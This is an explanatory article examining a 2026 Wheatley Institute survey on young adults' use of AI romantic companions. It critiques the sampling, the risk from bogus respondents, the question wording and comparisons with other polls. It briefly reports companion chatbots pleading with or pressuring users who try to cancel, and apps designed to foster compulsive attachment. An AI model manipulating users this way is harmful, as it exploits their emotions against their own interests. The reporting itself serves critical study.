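# The 2026 Wheatley Institute survey of AI romantic companions among young adults in relationships

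## The report and the technology it describes

On 19 May 2026, the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University and the Institute for Family Studies published a survey of 2,431 US adults aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) found that 15% of respondents often chatted with an AI romantic companion, meaning a chatbot used to simulate a romantic, sexual or emotional relationship. About half of these regular users had not been fully open about it with their human partner.

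Readers need four terms from survey research to weigh such figures. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who have signed up to take online surveys, usually for a reward. The respondents here came from such panels through the survey company Qualtrics. For a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from a list covering the population, so that everyone has a known chance of selection. The base of a percentage is the group it is a share of. The base of the 15% is all 2,431 respondents, but the half who were not fully open are half of the regular users only, so they are a few hundred people at most and under a tenth of the sample. A cross-sectional survey measures people once, so researchers cannot tell from it which of two linked things came first.

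### How an AI romantic companion works

An AI romantic companion runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to write plausible replies in a conversation. To make the model act as a girlfriend or boyfriend, the company or the user writes a description of a character, including a name, temperament, history and manner of speaking. The software gives the model this description along with the recent conversation, so that each reply is in character. It also keeps notes from earlier chats and feeds them back to the model, so the character can ask, for example, how last week's job interview went. Most of the exchange is text, but Willoughby and colleagues write that many of these chatbots also play out romantic or sexual scenarios, produce pictures or videos on request, and hold voice "calls".

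Replika is an early and much-studied app built for companionship. According to *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026), the software company Luka launched it in 2017, reportedly as a "digital monument" to a dead friend of its co-founder Eugenia Kuyda. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that it had 2 million users in early 2018 and over 30 million by August 2024. Users design an avatar, name it and pick the type of relationship, which may be friendship or romance.

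The fullest description of such apps comes from Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, who recorded a scripted walk through Replika and four competitors. Replika's sign-up included a lengthy questionnaire about the user's desires and mental health. The character then appeared as an animated figure in a room that the user could decorate, and a "diary" listed what it had supposedly done and thought while the user was away. In Nomi, the user described the character in free text and could then have voice calls, generated images and video, role-play and group chats with several characters. Paradot had a "dating space" with prompts for romantic scenes. (Rauh and colleagues found that Replika allowed only one character per user, while Manoli and colleagues describe users with several. The apps change often, which may be the explanation.)

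Subscriptions and virtual currencies pay for much of this, and the romantic features are hard to separate from the way the apps make money. Three of the five apps, Replika, Paradot and Linky, tracked the "relationship" in levels, with new levels unlocking features such as greater "intimacy". The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) describes the core design goal of companions as attachment rather than efficiency.

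A general chatbot such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI presents as a tool for tasks, has no built-in romantic partner. Users have to create one, typically by typing instructions about who the character is and how it should behave. This takes no knowledge of code, as *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) notes. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners, where most discussion of particular products concerned ChatGPT. They found many accounts of unplanned attachments that grew out of ordinary use. One member had spent several months on creative projects, problem-solving and poetry with the chatbot before anything romantic happened. Members may have reasons to tell the story this way, since an accidental romance sounds less lonely than a deliberate one, and the researchers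 observe that newcomers stress that their relationships were unplanned while fending off stereotypes about desperation.

A companion created in a general chatbot is also affected by decisions the company makes for reasons unrelated to companionship. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) drew on some 41,900 Reddit posts and comments, 43 survey responses and 13 interviews. It found that people in these relationships considered model changes and new safety rules more disruptive than the opinions of their friends or the public. Some responded by rewriting their instructions, and others moved the character to a competing service. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would support mature content for users who had verified their age, but by March 2026 it had abandoned the planned "adult mode". Replika's users have also had disruptive updates, but Replika sells companionship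 as its product.

Willoughby and colleagues report that ChatGPT was the platform their respondents used most. Others used Gemini or Grok, and many used specialised software, but the paper gives no percentages by platform. The study defined romantic AI companions as systems "designed to simulate romantic, sexual, or emotional relationships with users". Read strictly, this definition excludes ChatGPT, which was not designed for that purpose. Many respondents evidently read it more loosely, which is probably better for a study of couples, because what one partner does with a program matters more to the other than how a company markets it. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) similarly finds no meaningful distinction for policy between "AI companions" and other chatbots.

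On the loose reading, someone could count among the survey's "one in seven" regular users without ever having downloaded a companion app. ChatGPT's place at the top of the list also does not mean that romance is a common use of ChatGPT. Manoli and colleagues asked 101 heavy users of ChatGPT and 101 of Replika to rank sixteen roles the chatbot might play for them, with 16 as the highest score. "Partner" came last among the ChatGPT users, with an average of 2.7, compared with 10.0 among the Replika users. ChatGPT may lead among companion users because so many people already have it.

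### The authors and the two institutes

Brian Willoughby, the lead author, is a professor at Brigham Young University in Provo, Utah, where he helps direct the School of Family Life. He is also an associate editor of the *Journal of Sex Research* and a fellow of the Wheatley Institute, where Jason Carroll directs the Marriage and Family Initiative. Willoughby and Carroll are both senior fellows of the Institute for Family Studies. Michael Toscano runs the Family First Technology Initiative at the Institute for Family Studies, and his biography in the report describes him as a leader in national efforts to pass laws that make technology safer for children. Rebekah Hakala is a master's student at Brigham Young, and Katrina Morris is an undergraduate there.

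The Wheatley Institute says its research-supported work fortifies "the core institutions of family, religion, and constitutional government". The Institute for Family Studies says its mission is to strengthen marriage and family life and improve children's welfare through research and public education. It says that about half of American children grow up outside an intact, married family, considers this one of the most significant threats to the country's future, and wants family instability at the top of the policy agenda. These commitments help explain why the authors studied couples and why they write about companions as they do. The accuracy of the 15% figure depends on the sample and the questions, not on these commitments.

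*Secret Soulmates* is an institute report that the two organisations published themselves, without journal peer review. In February 2025 the Brigham Young group published an earlier US survey, the Wheatley Institute's *Counterfeit Connections*, in which nearly one in five adults had chatted with a simulated romantic partner. The same year, Willoughby, Carroll, Hakala and their colleague C. R. Dover published on the topic in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Social and Personal Relationships*.

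### The missing couples and the "counterfeit" argument

The 2025 survey covered adults in general. For the new one, the authors wanted to study people who use an AI companion while they have a partner, a group about whom, they write, there was almost no data. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Simulated Soulmates*, their summary of the findings, Willoughby, Carroll and Toscano write that most people picture the typical user as a lonely single adult, "probably a guy", who lacks dating options. They wanted to know how common companion use is among people in couples, what these people do with the chatbots, whether their partners know, and how the couples fare.

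Pataranutaporn and colleagues had already found people on Reddit who had both a human partner and an AI companion. One was torn between a boyfriend and an AI called Cipher. Another had a husband who welcomed her AI relationship because of the change he saw in her. But posts in a forum for enthusiasts cannot be used to estimate how many such people there are, which a survey can at least attempt.

The authors came to the data already convinced that AI companionship is "counterfeit", which they define as "a fraudulent imitation of something that has value". They therefore advise against words like "partner" and "relationship" for dealings with an AI. They argue that long-term relationships such as marriage go together with better health, well-being and finances, and that many of these benefits arise because two people support each other, work through their differences and set common goals. A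 chatbot can do none of this, in their view, because it has nothing to sacrifice and the user alone decides what the conversation is about, how it goes and when it stops. They say even this control is contrived, because developers have built companions to nudge people towards longer use and compulsive attachment, which is good for business.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group outside the marriage movement, had already used the word "counterfeit" in the title of its report on the industry, *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026). There is also direct evidence for the commercial point. Rauh and colleagues found design tricks that served the company at the user's expense in all five apps they examined. When the researchers typed that they were going to cancel and delete the app, most of the characters responded with expressions of sadness or pressure to give a reason. Nomi's reply included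 a plea not to go. These were single messages in short sessions, and none of the five apps was ChatGPT, the platform that the survey's respondents used most, so this part of the argument still needs separate evidence for ChatGPT.

"Fraudulent" is harder to defend. Fraud requires that somebody be deceived, and the heavy users whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed typically formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbot had "real" human qualities. In the accompanying survey, however, 28% of Replika users thought that AI was already sentient. The Wheatley authors could fairly answer that an imitation may crowd out the real thing even when it fools nobody, but they would need evidence of that effect.

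The claim that the user controls everything also goes too far. One member of the Reddit community wrote of being unable to stop crying when an "AI husband" of ten months turned cold, apparently after OpenAI had changed the model. But a refusal of this kind does not make the relationship reciprocal, because it comes from a company's decision about its product and not from someone with needs of their own. The authors therefore seem to be right about reciprocity, which is central to their argument. Whether a one-sided attachment must be bad for the user or the user's partner is a separate question.

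Willoughby and colleagues argue largely by analogy that AI companions could harm relationships. They read research on pornography as linking regular use to unrealistic expectations and dissatisfaction with a real partner, and they expect companions, which can also produce sexual material, to have similar effects. They also worry about what therapists call triangulation, where someone takes a couple's troubles to a third party instead of to the partner. An AI that always sides with the user would be a tempting third party, and the user might come to depend on it or even prefer it to the partner. The authors concede that most of these assumptions are untested.

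## Who answered the survey and what they were asked

To get direct evidence instead of relying on analogy, Willoughby and colleagues needed many young adults in couples who would answer intimate questions. They used Qualtrics to find them.

### Recruitment and screening

Qualtrics invited members of existing opt-in panels and first asked them some screening questions. The authors had set quotas, or target shares, for particular groups. The target for women was 52%. The regional targets were 38% for the South, 24% for the West, 21% for the Midwest and 17% for the Northeast, and the racial targets were 62% White, 18% Hispanic and 10% Black. With quotas like these, a company usually stops admitting members of a group once it has enough of them.

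Quotas make a sample resemble the country only on the traits they cover, and the survey had none for education, income or marital status. A sample could also have the right number of Southern women but too many who spend most of the day online. People who join survey panels may be more willing than other people to try chatbots, including romantic ones. The quotas were also based on the United States population as a whole, although people aged 18 to 30 in couples may have a rather different make-up.

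Those who passed the screening read a consent document that outlined the study and the question topics. Some people presumably left at this point, but the authors do not say how many. People curious about the subject had more reason to stay than those embarrassed by it, but people who secretly used AI companions might also have preferred not to answer, so it is hard to guess which way this skewed the results.

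The survey included attention checks, such as an instruction to select "strongly agree" if respondents were reading the question. Technical data from Qualtrics flagged possible bots (programs that fill in surveys automatically). The authors then looked for straight-lining, where someone picks the highest or lowest value for every item, and removed answers they judged inaccurate. They do not say how many people they removed for any of these reasons.

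The last step could have removed honest respondents, because a person who has never used an AI companion will truthfully answer "never" to a whole run of questions and look like a straight-liner. If the authors applied the rule to the companion questions, they would have excluded honest non-users and raised the share of users. This problem would not arise if they applied it only to questions where identical answers make no sense.

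Survey researchers usually correct any remaining imbalance by weighting, which means counting each answer from an under-represented group as slightly more than one answer. Willoughby and colleagues mention no weighting in their methods section or in the methodology paragraph of their press release, so the percentages appear to be unweighted shares of the people who answered.

They give no dates for the fieldwork either, and there are none in an interview with Willoughby in Deseret News (2026) on the day of publication. He told the newspaper it was "pretty clear" that use of romantic companions was rising, and that the open question was how fast. If he is right, figures for the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026 could differ noticeably, and readers cannot tell which period the 15% describes.

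### How the final sample compares with the population

The final sample had 2,431 people, with an average age of 25.3. Women made up 58.9% of the sample, above the 52% target. Of all respondents, 55.9% were White (target 62%), 11.4% were Hispanic (target 18%), 9.3% were Black (target 10%) and 4.5% were Asian. Another 19.0% were in an "other" group, which combined people who were biracial, American Indian, Pacific Islander or Alaskan Native with those who described their race as "other".

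The sample probably has extra women because single people were excluded. The phrase "final sample of young adults within romantic relationships" suggests that Qualtrics filled the quotas for a larger group and that the researchers then removed the single people. Women in their twenties are more often in couples than men of the same age, because many have older partners. Weighting the sample to make women 52% of it would raise the headline share, those who often chat with a companion, by only about a third of a percentage point, since men reported somewhat more use.

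The racial makeup of the sample is more puzzling. The quotas left 10% for people who were not White, Hispanic or Black, but this group made up 23.5% of the final sample. Dropping single people could hardly account for a gap that large. Perhaps the screening and the main survey asked about race differently, so that someone who ticked both "White" and "Hispanic" counted towards the Hispanic quota at first and as biracial later. The authors do not explain the gap. Their figures for religion are also hard to check, because 42.2% of respondents were grouped under "another affiliation", which includes Latter-day Saints, Jews, agnostics and atheists.

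The sample stands out most for its mix of sexual orientations. Of the respondents, 68.0% described themselves as completely or mostly heterosexual, 16.9% as bisexual and 15.1% as completely or mostly homosexual, so the last two groups make up 32.0% of the sample. National estimates for young adults vary with the method. Gallup's *LGBTQ+ Identification Holds at 9% in U.S.* reports that 23% of adults under 30 interviewed by telephone in 2025 identified as lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender or something else other than heterosexual. The polling organisation PRRI (2026) puts the share at two in ten for ages 18 to 29, from a mostly probability-based sample. The HRC Foundation, part of a gay and transgender rights organisation, estimated nearly 32% for ages 18 to 24 and 22% for ages 25 to 34, from about 2.4 million responses to a Census Bureau survey from 2021 to 2024. People filled in both the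 Census survey and the Wheatley survey online and in private, which may make them more willing to disclose their identity. Compared with the Census survey estimates, 32% is somewhat high for a group with an average age of 25.

The breakdown of that total is much stranger, because 15.1% of the Wheatley sample is gay or lesbian, nearly as many as are bisexual. According to Gallup, bisexual people far outnumber gay and lesbian people among young Americans. Metro Weekly, a magazine for gay readers in Washington, reports that 16 points of Gallup's 23% are bisexual, which leaves about 7 for gay, lesbian, transgender and other identities combined. The HRC Foundation classes 30% of LGBTQ+ adults of all ages as lesbian or gay. Applying that share to its young age groups gives 7% to 10%, which is probably too high given how many of the young are bisexual. If the true share among young adults is 7%,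 gay men and lesbians would have to be more than twice as likely as everyone else their age to have a partner to make up 15.1% of a sample of people in relationships.

Part of the gap may come from the wording. Some people will choose "mostly homosexual" on a scale but would call themselves bisexual or queer if a pollster offered those words. The panels may also have a larger share of gay members than the country does. Some respondents may have clicked at random without reading the question. On a five-step scale from "completely heterosexual" to "completely homosexual", they would land on one of the two homosexual steps 40% of the time. But random clicking cannot easily explain the whole gap, because about a quarter of the sample would have to be doing it to raise a true 7% to 15.1%.

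Whatever its cause, the excess of gay respondents may affect the finding that 15% often chat with a companion. The models of relationship quality control for sexual orientation, but the 15% figure is not adjusted for it. If gay respondents use companions more than others do, having twice as many of them as there should be inflates the figure. If some of them answered carelessly, that also inflates it.

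### Bogus respondents

Survey researchers call people or programs that answer carelessly or falsely "bogus respondents". They are mainly a problem in opt-in panels. Members can take as many surveys as they like, so they can earn more rewards by finishing quickly and claiming whatever traits get them past the screening. Nobody can volunteer for a probability sample, which keeps out people who are after the rewards.

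The best-known example of a misleading opt-in poll result concerns Holocaust denial. In a December 2023 opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, and the result made headlines. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asked the same question in the same words to 5,140 adults from its own panel, which it recruits at random by post. Pew's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reported in March 2024 that 3% of adults under 30 agreed. The two polls also differed on abortion. In the opt-in poll, 48% of young adults wanted it to be illegal always or in all but special circumstances, compared with 23% in Pew's.

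In an earlier experiment, in February 2022, Pew asked opt-in respondents whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Among those who gave their age as under 30, 12% said yes, although the true share rounds to zero.

These cases show why rare behaviour among young people is hard to measure with opt-in panels. When hardly anyone does something, almost every false answer is a false "yes", and there are too few false "no" answers to balance them. Bogus respondents also disproportionately claim to be young. The Wheatley survey had both risk factors, because it asked people aged 18 to 30 about something most of them do not do often.

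Pew has since compared several ways of identifying bogus respondents, using a November 2024 survey of 11,114 opt-in respondents (Mercer, 2026, *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*). Mercer asked about four things that virtually nobody has done. Of the respondents, 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network that Pew had invented, and 9% said they had received payments in 2023 from a railway agency that ceased to exist in 1920. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 8% said they had served on a type of icebreaker of which only two were ever built. Altogether, 18% claimed at least one of the four.

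Mercer also counted people who said "yes" to at least ten of fifteen unrelated questions, many of them about uncommon characteristics. They were 7% of all respondents and 10% of those aged 18 to 29. After he removed everyone caught by the trap questions, the share fell to 1% overall and no more than 2% in any age or ethnic group, so trap questions of this kind seem to catch at least the most blatant cases.

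The Wheatley survey relied on other methods. According to Mercer, research at Pew and elsewhere has found that looking for straight-liners misses most bogus respondents, and so do many attention checks, which can also confuse honest people. An instruction to "select strongly agree" catches people who aren't reading, but not those who read well enough to follow it and then give whatever answers seem likely to keep the survey going. Willoughby and colleagues followed common practice, and their checks will have removed some bad data. But they describe no question about an impossible behaviour, which would have let readers judge how much was left.

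### What bogus answers could do to the 15%

Suppose that 10% of partnered young adults chat often with an AI romantic companion, but that 7% of survey respondents are bogus and three quarters of these tick "often". Honest respondents would contribute 9.3 percentage points (10% of 93%) and bogus ones 5.25 points (75% of 7%). The survey would then show 14.6%, very close to the published figure, and 36% of its apparent users would be bogus.

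In general, if t is the true rate, b the share of respondents who are bogus and q the share of those who tick "often", then

observed rate = (1 − b) × t + b × q.

The 7% has some support. Besides Mercer's count of implausible "yes" answers, there is Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls from Bogus Respondents* (2020), which drew on more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources. In the opt-in sources, Pew Research Center put the share of bogus respondents at about 4% to 7%. The three quarters is only an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

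| Bogus respondents (hypothetical) | Of these, tick "often" | Survey shows, if the true rate is 10% | Bogus share of apparent users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | None | 9.3% | 0% |
| 7% | 25%, as in random clicking on four options | 11.1% | 16% |
| 7% | 75% | 14.6% | 36% |
| 10% | 75% | 16.5% | 45% |

Two sources suggest that q is high. Pew found in 2020 that bogus respondents tend to choose positive answers rather than click at random, and the survey company SSRS says they cause an often extreme "positivity bias". The most positive answer available here is "often". However, Mercer found that inattentive respondents favour options near the top of a list. Among 18- to 29-year-olds, moving an answer to the top raised its share by 11 points on average. If the Wheatley survey listed "never" first, as the numbering from 1 to 4 suggests, this habit would push answers towards "never" and hide some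 real users.

The published results only loosely limit the size of the problem. Of the main behaviours, masturbating while talking to a companion was the least common, and 8% of respondents said they did it "often". People who ticked "often" for everything, regardless of the truth, therefore cannot have been more than about 8% of the sample. The hypothetical 5.25% is below that limit, so these percentages neither rule it out nor support it, since people who really did all these things often would give the same answers.

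Since late 2025, researchers have also argued about survey answers written by AI. Sean Westwood, a professor of government at Dartmouth College, built and tested a program that could take surveys on its own. He concludes in the abstract, reprinted in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a human. If so, attention checks are a weak defence against this kind of fraud, because a program that can write a sensible paragraph can also follow an instruction to select "strongly agree".

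Whether such programs are common in real surveys is another matter. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study from April 2026 that examined some 4,800 responses from twelve companies and found that under 1% contained text that was probably not written by a human. Among 400 responses from a thirteenth company, the study flagged about 16%. The survey company Prolific funded the work and made the detection tool, so it had an interest in the answer, but the contrast between suppliers is striking. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others have overstated the danger and run separate risks together. (One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.)

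For now, people seem to be a larger part of the problem than bots. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Leib Litman describes finding that apparent bots were really people in other countries, often with little English, who wanted the money. Mercer classed only about 1% of the written answers in his 2024 survey as probable AI, though he notes that he may have missed subtler ones. A false "often" adds one apparent user to the Wheatley figure whether a person or a program ticked it.

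### What "often" meant

Respondents rated how often they engaged with romantic AI companions on a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (often). The question about chatting began "Have you ever" and described a companion "that acts like a committed romantic partner". That description is narrower than the study's general definition, which also included sexual and emotional relationships. Someone who confides in ChatGPT about a bad day at work should have answered "never", but might not have if they read the definition broadly.

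"Often" doesn't specify a frequency. One person might use it to mean every evening, and another to mean four times a year because even that seemed a lot for something so unusual. Willoughby and colleagues mostly replace it with "regularly", which suggests a habit. They say they believe, based on other surveys, that "often" means at least once a month. That is a reasonable guess, but they did not ask, and their respondents may have meant something else. A question offering "daily", "weekly" and "monthly" would have settled this with no extra effort.

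The question also does not specify a time period. A man who talked to an AI girlfriend every night two years ago, and stopped when he met his wife, could truthfully say that he had "often" done so. The authors present the result as use during a relationship. This is no doubt true for many respondents, since they went on to answer questions about whether their partner knew. The Institute for Family Studies, in its summary of the findings, suggests that some users may have begun before they met their partner and never stopped. Others may have begun before and stopped, and the question does not distinguish them from current users.

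The survey also relied on respondents' own reports that they were married, engaged or in a committed dating relationship. The Institute for Family Studies paraphrases committed dating as "seriously dating", which may mean something quite different at 19 than at 29.

### Use by behaviour, sex and relationship status

Chatting was the most common behaviour, at 15%, followed by romantic or sexual role-play with a companion, which 13% said they did often, and generating sexually explicit content, at 11%. The share who often dealt with more than one companion or platform was also 11%. These percentages can't be added together because the groups overlap. For example, 9% of the sample both chatted and role-played often. The authors broke down the four main behaviours by sex and relationship status. They reported dating and engaged respondents separately, and the table gives the lower and higher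 of the two figures.

| Share answering "often" | All | Men | Women | Dating or engaged | Married |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatted with a companion | 15% | 17.7% | 13–14% | 10.5–13.3% | 17.3% |
| Role-played romantically or sexually | 13% | 15.2% | 11.7% | 12.2–13.7% | 14.5% |
| Generated sexual content | 11% | 13–14% | 9.8% | 10.6–11.4% | 12.7% |
| Masturbated while talking to a companion | 8% | 12.3% | 5.9% | 7.8–8.0% | 10.9% |

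(The last row does not quite add up. With the shares of men and women in the sample, the overall figure should be about 8.5%, and the breakdown by relationship status also points to something nearer 9%. The authors may have rounded down, or some people may have skipped a question.)

Men reported more of every activity, but the differences are modest except in the last row, masturbation, where men were about twice as likely as women to answer "often". Willoughby and colleagues call the gender gap generally small, which is fair for chatting and role-play. They also report that every difference was statistically significant at p < .001, meaning that if men and women were alike, chance alone would produce gaps this large in fewer than one in a thousand samples. A simple comparison of the "often" shares gives that result only for masturbation, while for role-play p is about .01. The researchers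 may have compared answers across the whole four-point scale, which uses more information than the top category alone.

Bogus respondents might account for some of the gap between men and women. Mercer's trap questions flagged men at a rate 9 percentage points higher than women, and people who falsely claim to be male users would raise the men's figures more than the women's. His numbers come from adults of all ages, so they don't show how much of the difference among young couples is real.

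Married respondents reported higher use on all four measures. They differed significantly from dating respondents (p < .05), but most of their differences from engaged respondents were not significant. This pattern is surprising if companions are seen as a substitute for a partner among people who have none, and it deserves a second survey. But the comparison does not adjust for age, income or children, and married people under 31 probably differ from those who are dating in all three. The oldest respondents were 30, so none were decades into a marriage.

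False answers distort the figures for rarer behaviours more. If 7% of respondents were bogus and three quarters of them ticked "often" for every behaviour, a true rate of only about 3% would produce the 8% for masturbation, and a true rate of 10.5% would produce the 15% for chatting. The 8% is the most lurid figure in the report, and it would be the least reliable because two thirds of the people in it would be bogus.

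In the body of the report, 15% of respondents often chatted with an AI romantic companion, and another 34% had "at least experimented" with doing so. The figure corresponding to that 34% for sexual content is 27%. Taken at face value, the chatting figures mean that about half of young adults in couples have tried an AI romantic companion. However, the executive summary says that "another 20% to 30%" had experimented with using a companion, and the press release and Willoughby and colleagues on the institute's web page repeat that range. The range fits the figure for sexual content but not the one for chatting, which is the behaviour behind the headline. The authors may have meant a rough range across several behaviours, like the "10% to 15%" the summary gives for ongoing use.

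"Experimented" is also a loose name for the two middle answers on the four-point scale. The methods section gives labels only for the ends of the scale, but another question used "never", "rarely", "sometimes" and "often". If this question used the same labels, the 34% includes people who "sometimes" chat with a companion, and some of them may do it every week. Whether someone counted as a regular user or an experimenter would then depend on how they understood "sometimes" and "often".

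### The margin of error

For a random sample of this size, the usual 95% margin of error on a result of 15% is

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 2,431) ≈ 0.014,

or 1.4 percentage points either way. If researchers drew many such samples from the same population, about 95 in 100 would give a figure within 1.4 points of the truth. For the men alone, of whom there were about 1,000, the margin on their 17.7% is 2.4 points.

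The margin-of-error formula assumes that respondents were chosen at random and answered truthfully. With an opt-in panel, nobody knows how likely any given person was to be in the sample, so the formula behind the 1.4-point margin doesn't strictly apply. The margin also covers only chance variation in who was sampled. An unusual mix of panel members, false answers and different understandings of "often" can each move the result by more than 1.4 points, and a larger sample wouldn't remove these errors. With ten times as many respondents, the margin would shrink to under half a point, but if 7% of them were still bogus and answered in the same way, the hypothetical true rate of 10% would still come out as 14.6%.

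## How the figure compares with other surveys

If surveys with different panels and questions also found about 15%, careless answers on one panel or an odd reading of "often" would be unlikely to explain the Wheatley result. A larger Wheatley sample could not provide that check. Willoughby and colleagues call their figure "slightly higher" than that of a Gallup survey in which 10% of people aged 18 to 28 had used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month. They add that "even the most conservative of recent estimates" show a trend worth attention. But published estimates range from under 1% to 35%, mostly because pollsters have asked different people about different things.

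### Making the figures comparable

Two percentages are comparable only if they describe the same population, behaviour and period, and are shares of the same base. A wrong base is the easiest of these to correct. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 from the Pew Research Center's randomly recruited panel. They asked only the chatbot users among them whether they ever used chatbots for companionship, and 8% said yes. Chatbot users were 49% of all adults. To convert such a figure, multiply:

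share of everyone = share of the subgroup × the subgroup's share of everyone

Multiplying 8% by 49% gives about 4% of all adults. Pew Research Center (2026) reports both numbers, and a journalist could truthfully use either.

The result can depend even more on how often someone must use AI this way to be counted. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), which describes a British experiment on chatbots that seek a relationship with the user, reports an initial survey of 2,028 UK adults. In that survey, 33% had turned to AI for company, conversation or emotional support at least once in the previous twelve months, but only 8% did so every week and 4% every day.

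Small changes in the behaviour a survey asks about can also change its results a lot. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Relationships* reports that fewer than 1% of young adults who were neither married nor cohabiting already had an AI romantic partner. In the Wheatley Institute's survey published in February 2025, about a quarter of young adults had chatted with an AI that simulated a romantic partner. The two populations differ somewhat, but most of the gap must come from the difference between having an AI partner and having ever chatted with an AI that simulates one.

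Survey figures can be adjusted for a difference in population only if the pollster publishes a breakdown. The most important difference here is age. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support from chatbots* (2026) reports that 7% of adults under 30 and 1% of those aged 65 and over use chatbots for companionship, so a figure for all adults will usually understate use among the young.

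### Romantic use in the past few months

The Gallup survey is the closest to the Wheatley survey in respondents' ages. Researchers at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, led it with Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation, and published the results in the *Harvard Business Review*. EMARKETER's *Gen Z Adults Tend to Use AI for Productivity* (2026) reports that the survey covered 2,473 US adults aged 18 to 28 in October 2025, and describes the sample as nationally representative.

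It is less clear whether the 10% is a share of all the young adults Gallup surveyed or only of the 74% who had used a chatbot in the past month. If Gallup put the girlfriend or boyfriend question only to those users, the rate among all young adults would be 7.4% (10% × 74%). Willoughby and colleagues present the 10% as a share of everyone aged 18 to 28. The Up and Up, a newsletter about Generation Z, does the same with the figures for other uses in *Good luck banning AI*, but it is unreliable on this point. Its text says that 16% "of those young adults" who used chatbots had done so when told not to, while its subtitle gives the figure as "1 in 6 Gen Z adults". If the text is right, the share of all young adults would be 12%, or about 1 in 8.

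One figure in the newsletter weakly suggests that the base is all young adults, not only chatbot users. The newsletter reports that 65% of young adults use AI as a substitute for Google. If that is a share of all young adults, it equals 88% of those who use chatbots. Pew's figures for adults under 30 give a similar ratio. *Gen Z believes using AI is making their colleagues dumb and lazy* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports them as 54% who use chatbots to search for information and 66% who use chatbots at all, so 82% of users search with them. But replacing Google is not quite the same as searching for information, so both 7.4% and 10% remain possible.

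Even on the higher reading, "slightly higher" understates the Wheatley result. Fifteen percent is 1.5 times ten percent, and with samples of this size, chance alone would very rarely produce a five-point gap. If the two groups of young people were alike and understood the questions as intended, the Wheatley figure should have been the lower one. Gallup counted anyone who had had even one romantic chat in the past month, whereas Wheatley counted only people who chose "often".

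A survey from the same week as the Wheatley report produced a far smaller figure. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports on a poll that Elon University designed and the polling firm YouGov ran from 18 to 22 May 2026. YouGov screened 4,031 adult internet users and found that 27% used AI socially or emotionally. These 1,000 people answered the full questionnaire, and 9% of them had used AI for "romantic chat" in the past six months, which is 2.4% of adult internet users (27% × 9%).

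The 27% is easy to misread because *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), the Imagining the Digital Future Center's illustrated report on the same poll, calls all these people "AI companion users". The group includes anyone who had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, which ranged from amusing themselves to romantic chat. Two thirds of the group had used it for entertainment, which was enough on its own to qualify.

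Among internet users aged 18 to 29, 36% belonged to the companion group. Rainie and Husser do not report romantic chat separately for that age band, but among companion users aged 18 to 44, the share who used AI for it was 10%. If that share also holds for companion users under 30, about 3.6% of young adults online had recently used AI for romantic chat.

The under-30s could well be above the average for everyone under 45. They probably make up around two fifths of the companion users under 45. If every romantic chatter under 45 were also under 30, which is surely too extreme an assumption, 25% of companion users under 30 would have had romantic chats (10% ÷ 0.4). The rate among all young adults online would then be 9% (25% × 36%), still well short of 15%.

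Several differences between the surveys help explain the gap. YouGov's respondents ticked romantic chat on a list of eleven uses, and people generally tick fewer items on a list than they say yes to when asked about each one separately. The Elon question covered six months, while the Wheatley question had no time limit. "Romantic chat" may also have sounded too sentimental to people whose chats were mainly sexual. Some of them may have ticked "roleplay scenarios" instead, an item chosen by 19% of companion users under 45, but that item covered practising situations in general. Counting all of these role-players as romantic users, and assuming none had also ticked romantic chat, would bring the share of young adults to only about 10%.

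The type of sample explains less than one might expect, because YouGov also uses an opt-in panel, which left the Elon poll open to some of the same false answers. YouGov did match its respondents to census data on age, sex, race and education and then weight them, steps the Wheatley report does not mention. But the 9% comes from only about 90 people, and the Elon sample, like Gallup's, includes single people.

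### How many have ever tried it

The Brigham Young group's own 2025 survey seems to support a higher figure. *Romantic AI use is surprisingly common and linked to poorer mental health* (Dolan, 2025) describes the journal version, for which a quota sample of 2,969 US adults completed an online questionnaire. Nearly 19% of them, and over a quarter of those aged 18 to 29, had used a chatbot designed to simulate a romantic partner. The Wheatley Institute gives figures of 31% for young adult men and 23% for young adult women.

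The figure counts everyone who had ever chatted with a romantic AI. The Wheatley Institute's summary says that respondents "have chatted" with such a system, and Dolan writes that the researchers asked whether people had used one, then asked only those who said yes how often. But *Secret Soulmates* describes the same result as 1 in 4 people in their twenties reporting "some regular engagement". The published figures on frequency do not support that wording. About 16% of the people who had chatted with a romantic AI had sexual conversations with it at least weekly, which is about 3% of the whole sample (16% × 19%). Including weekly non-sexual chats would raise that share, but no figure for them has been published.

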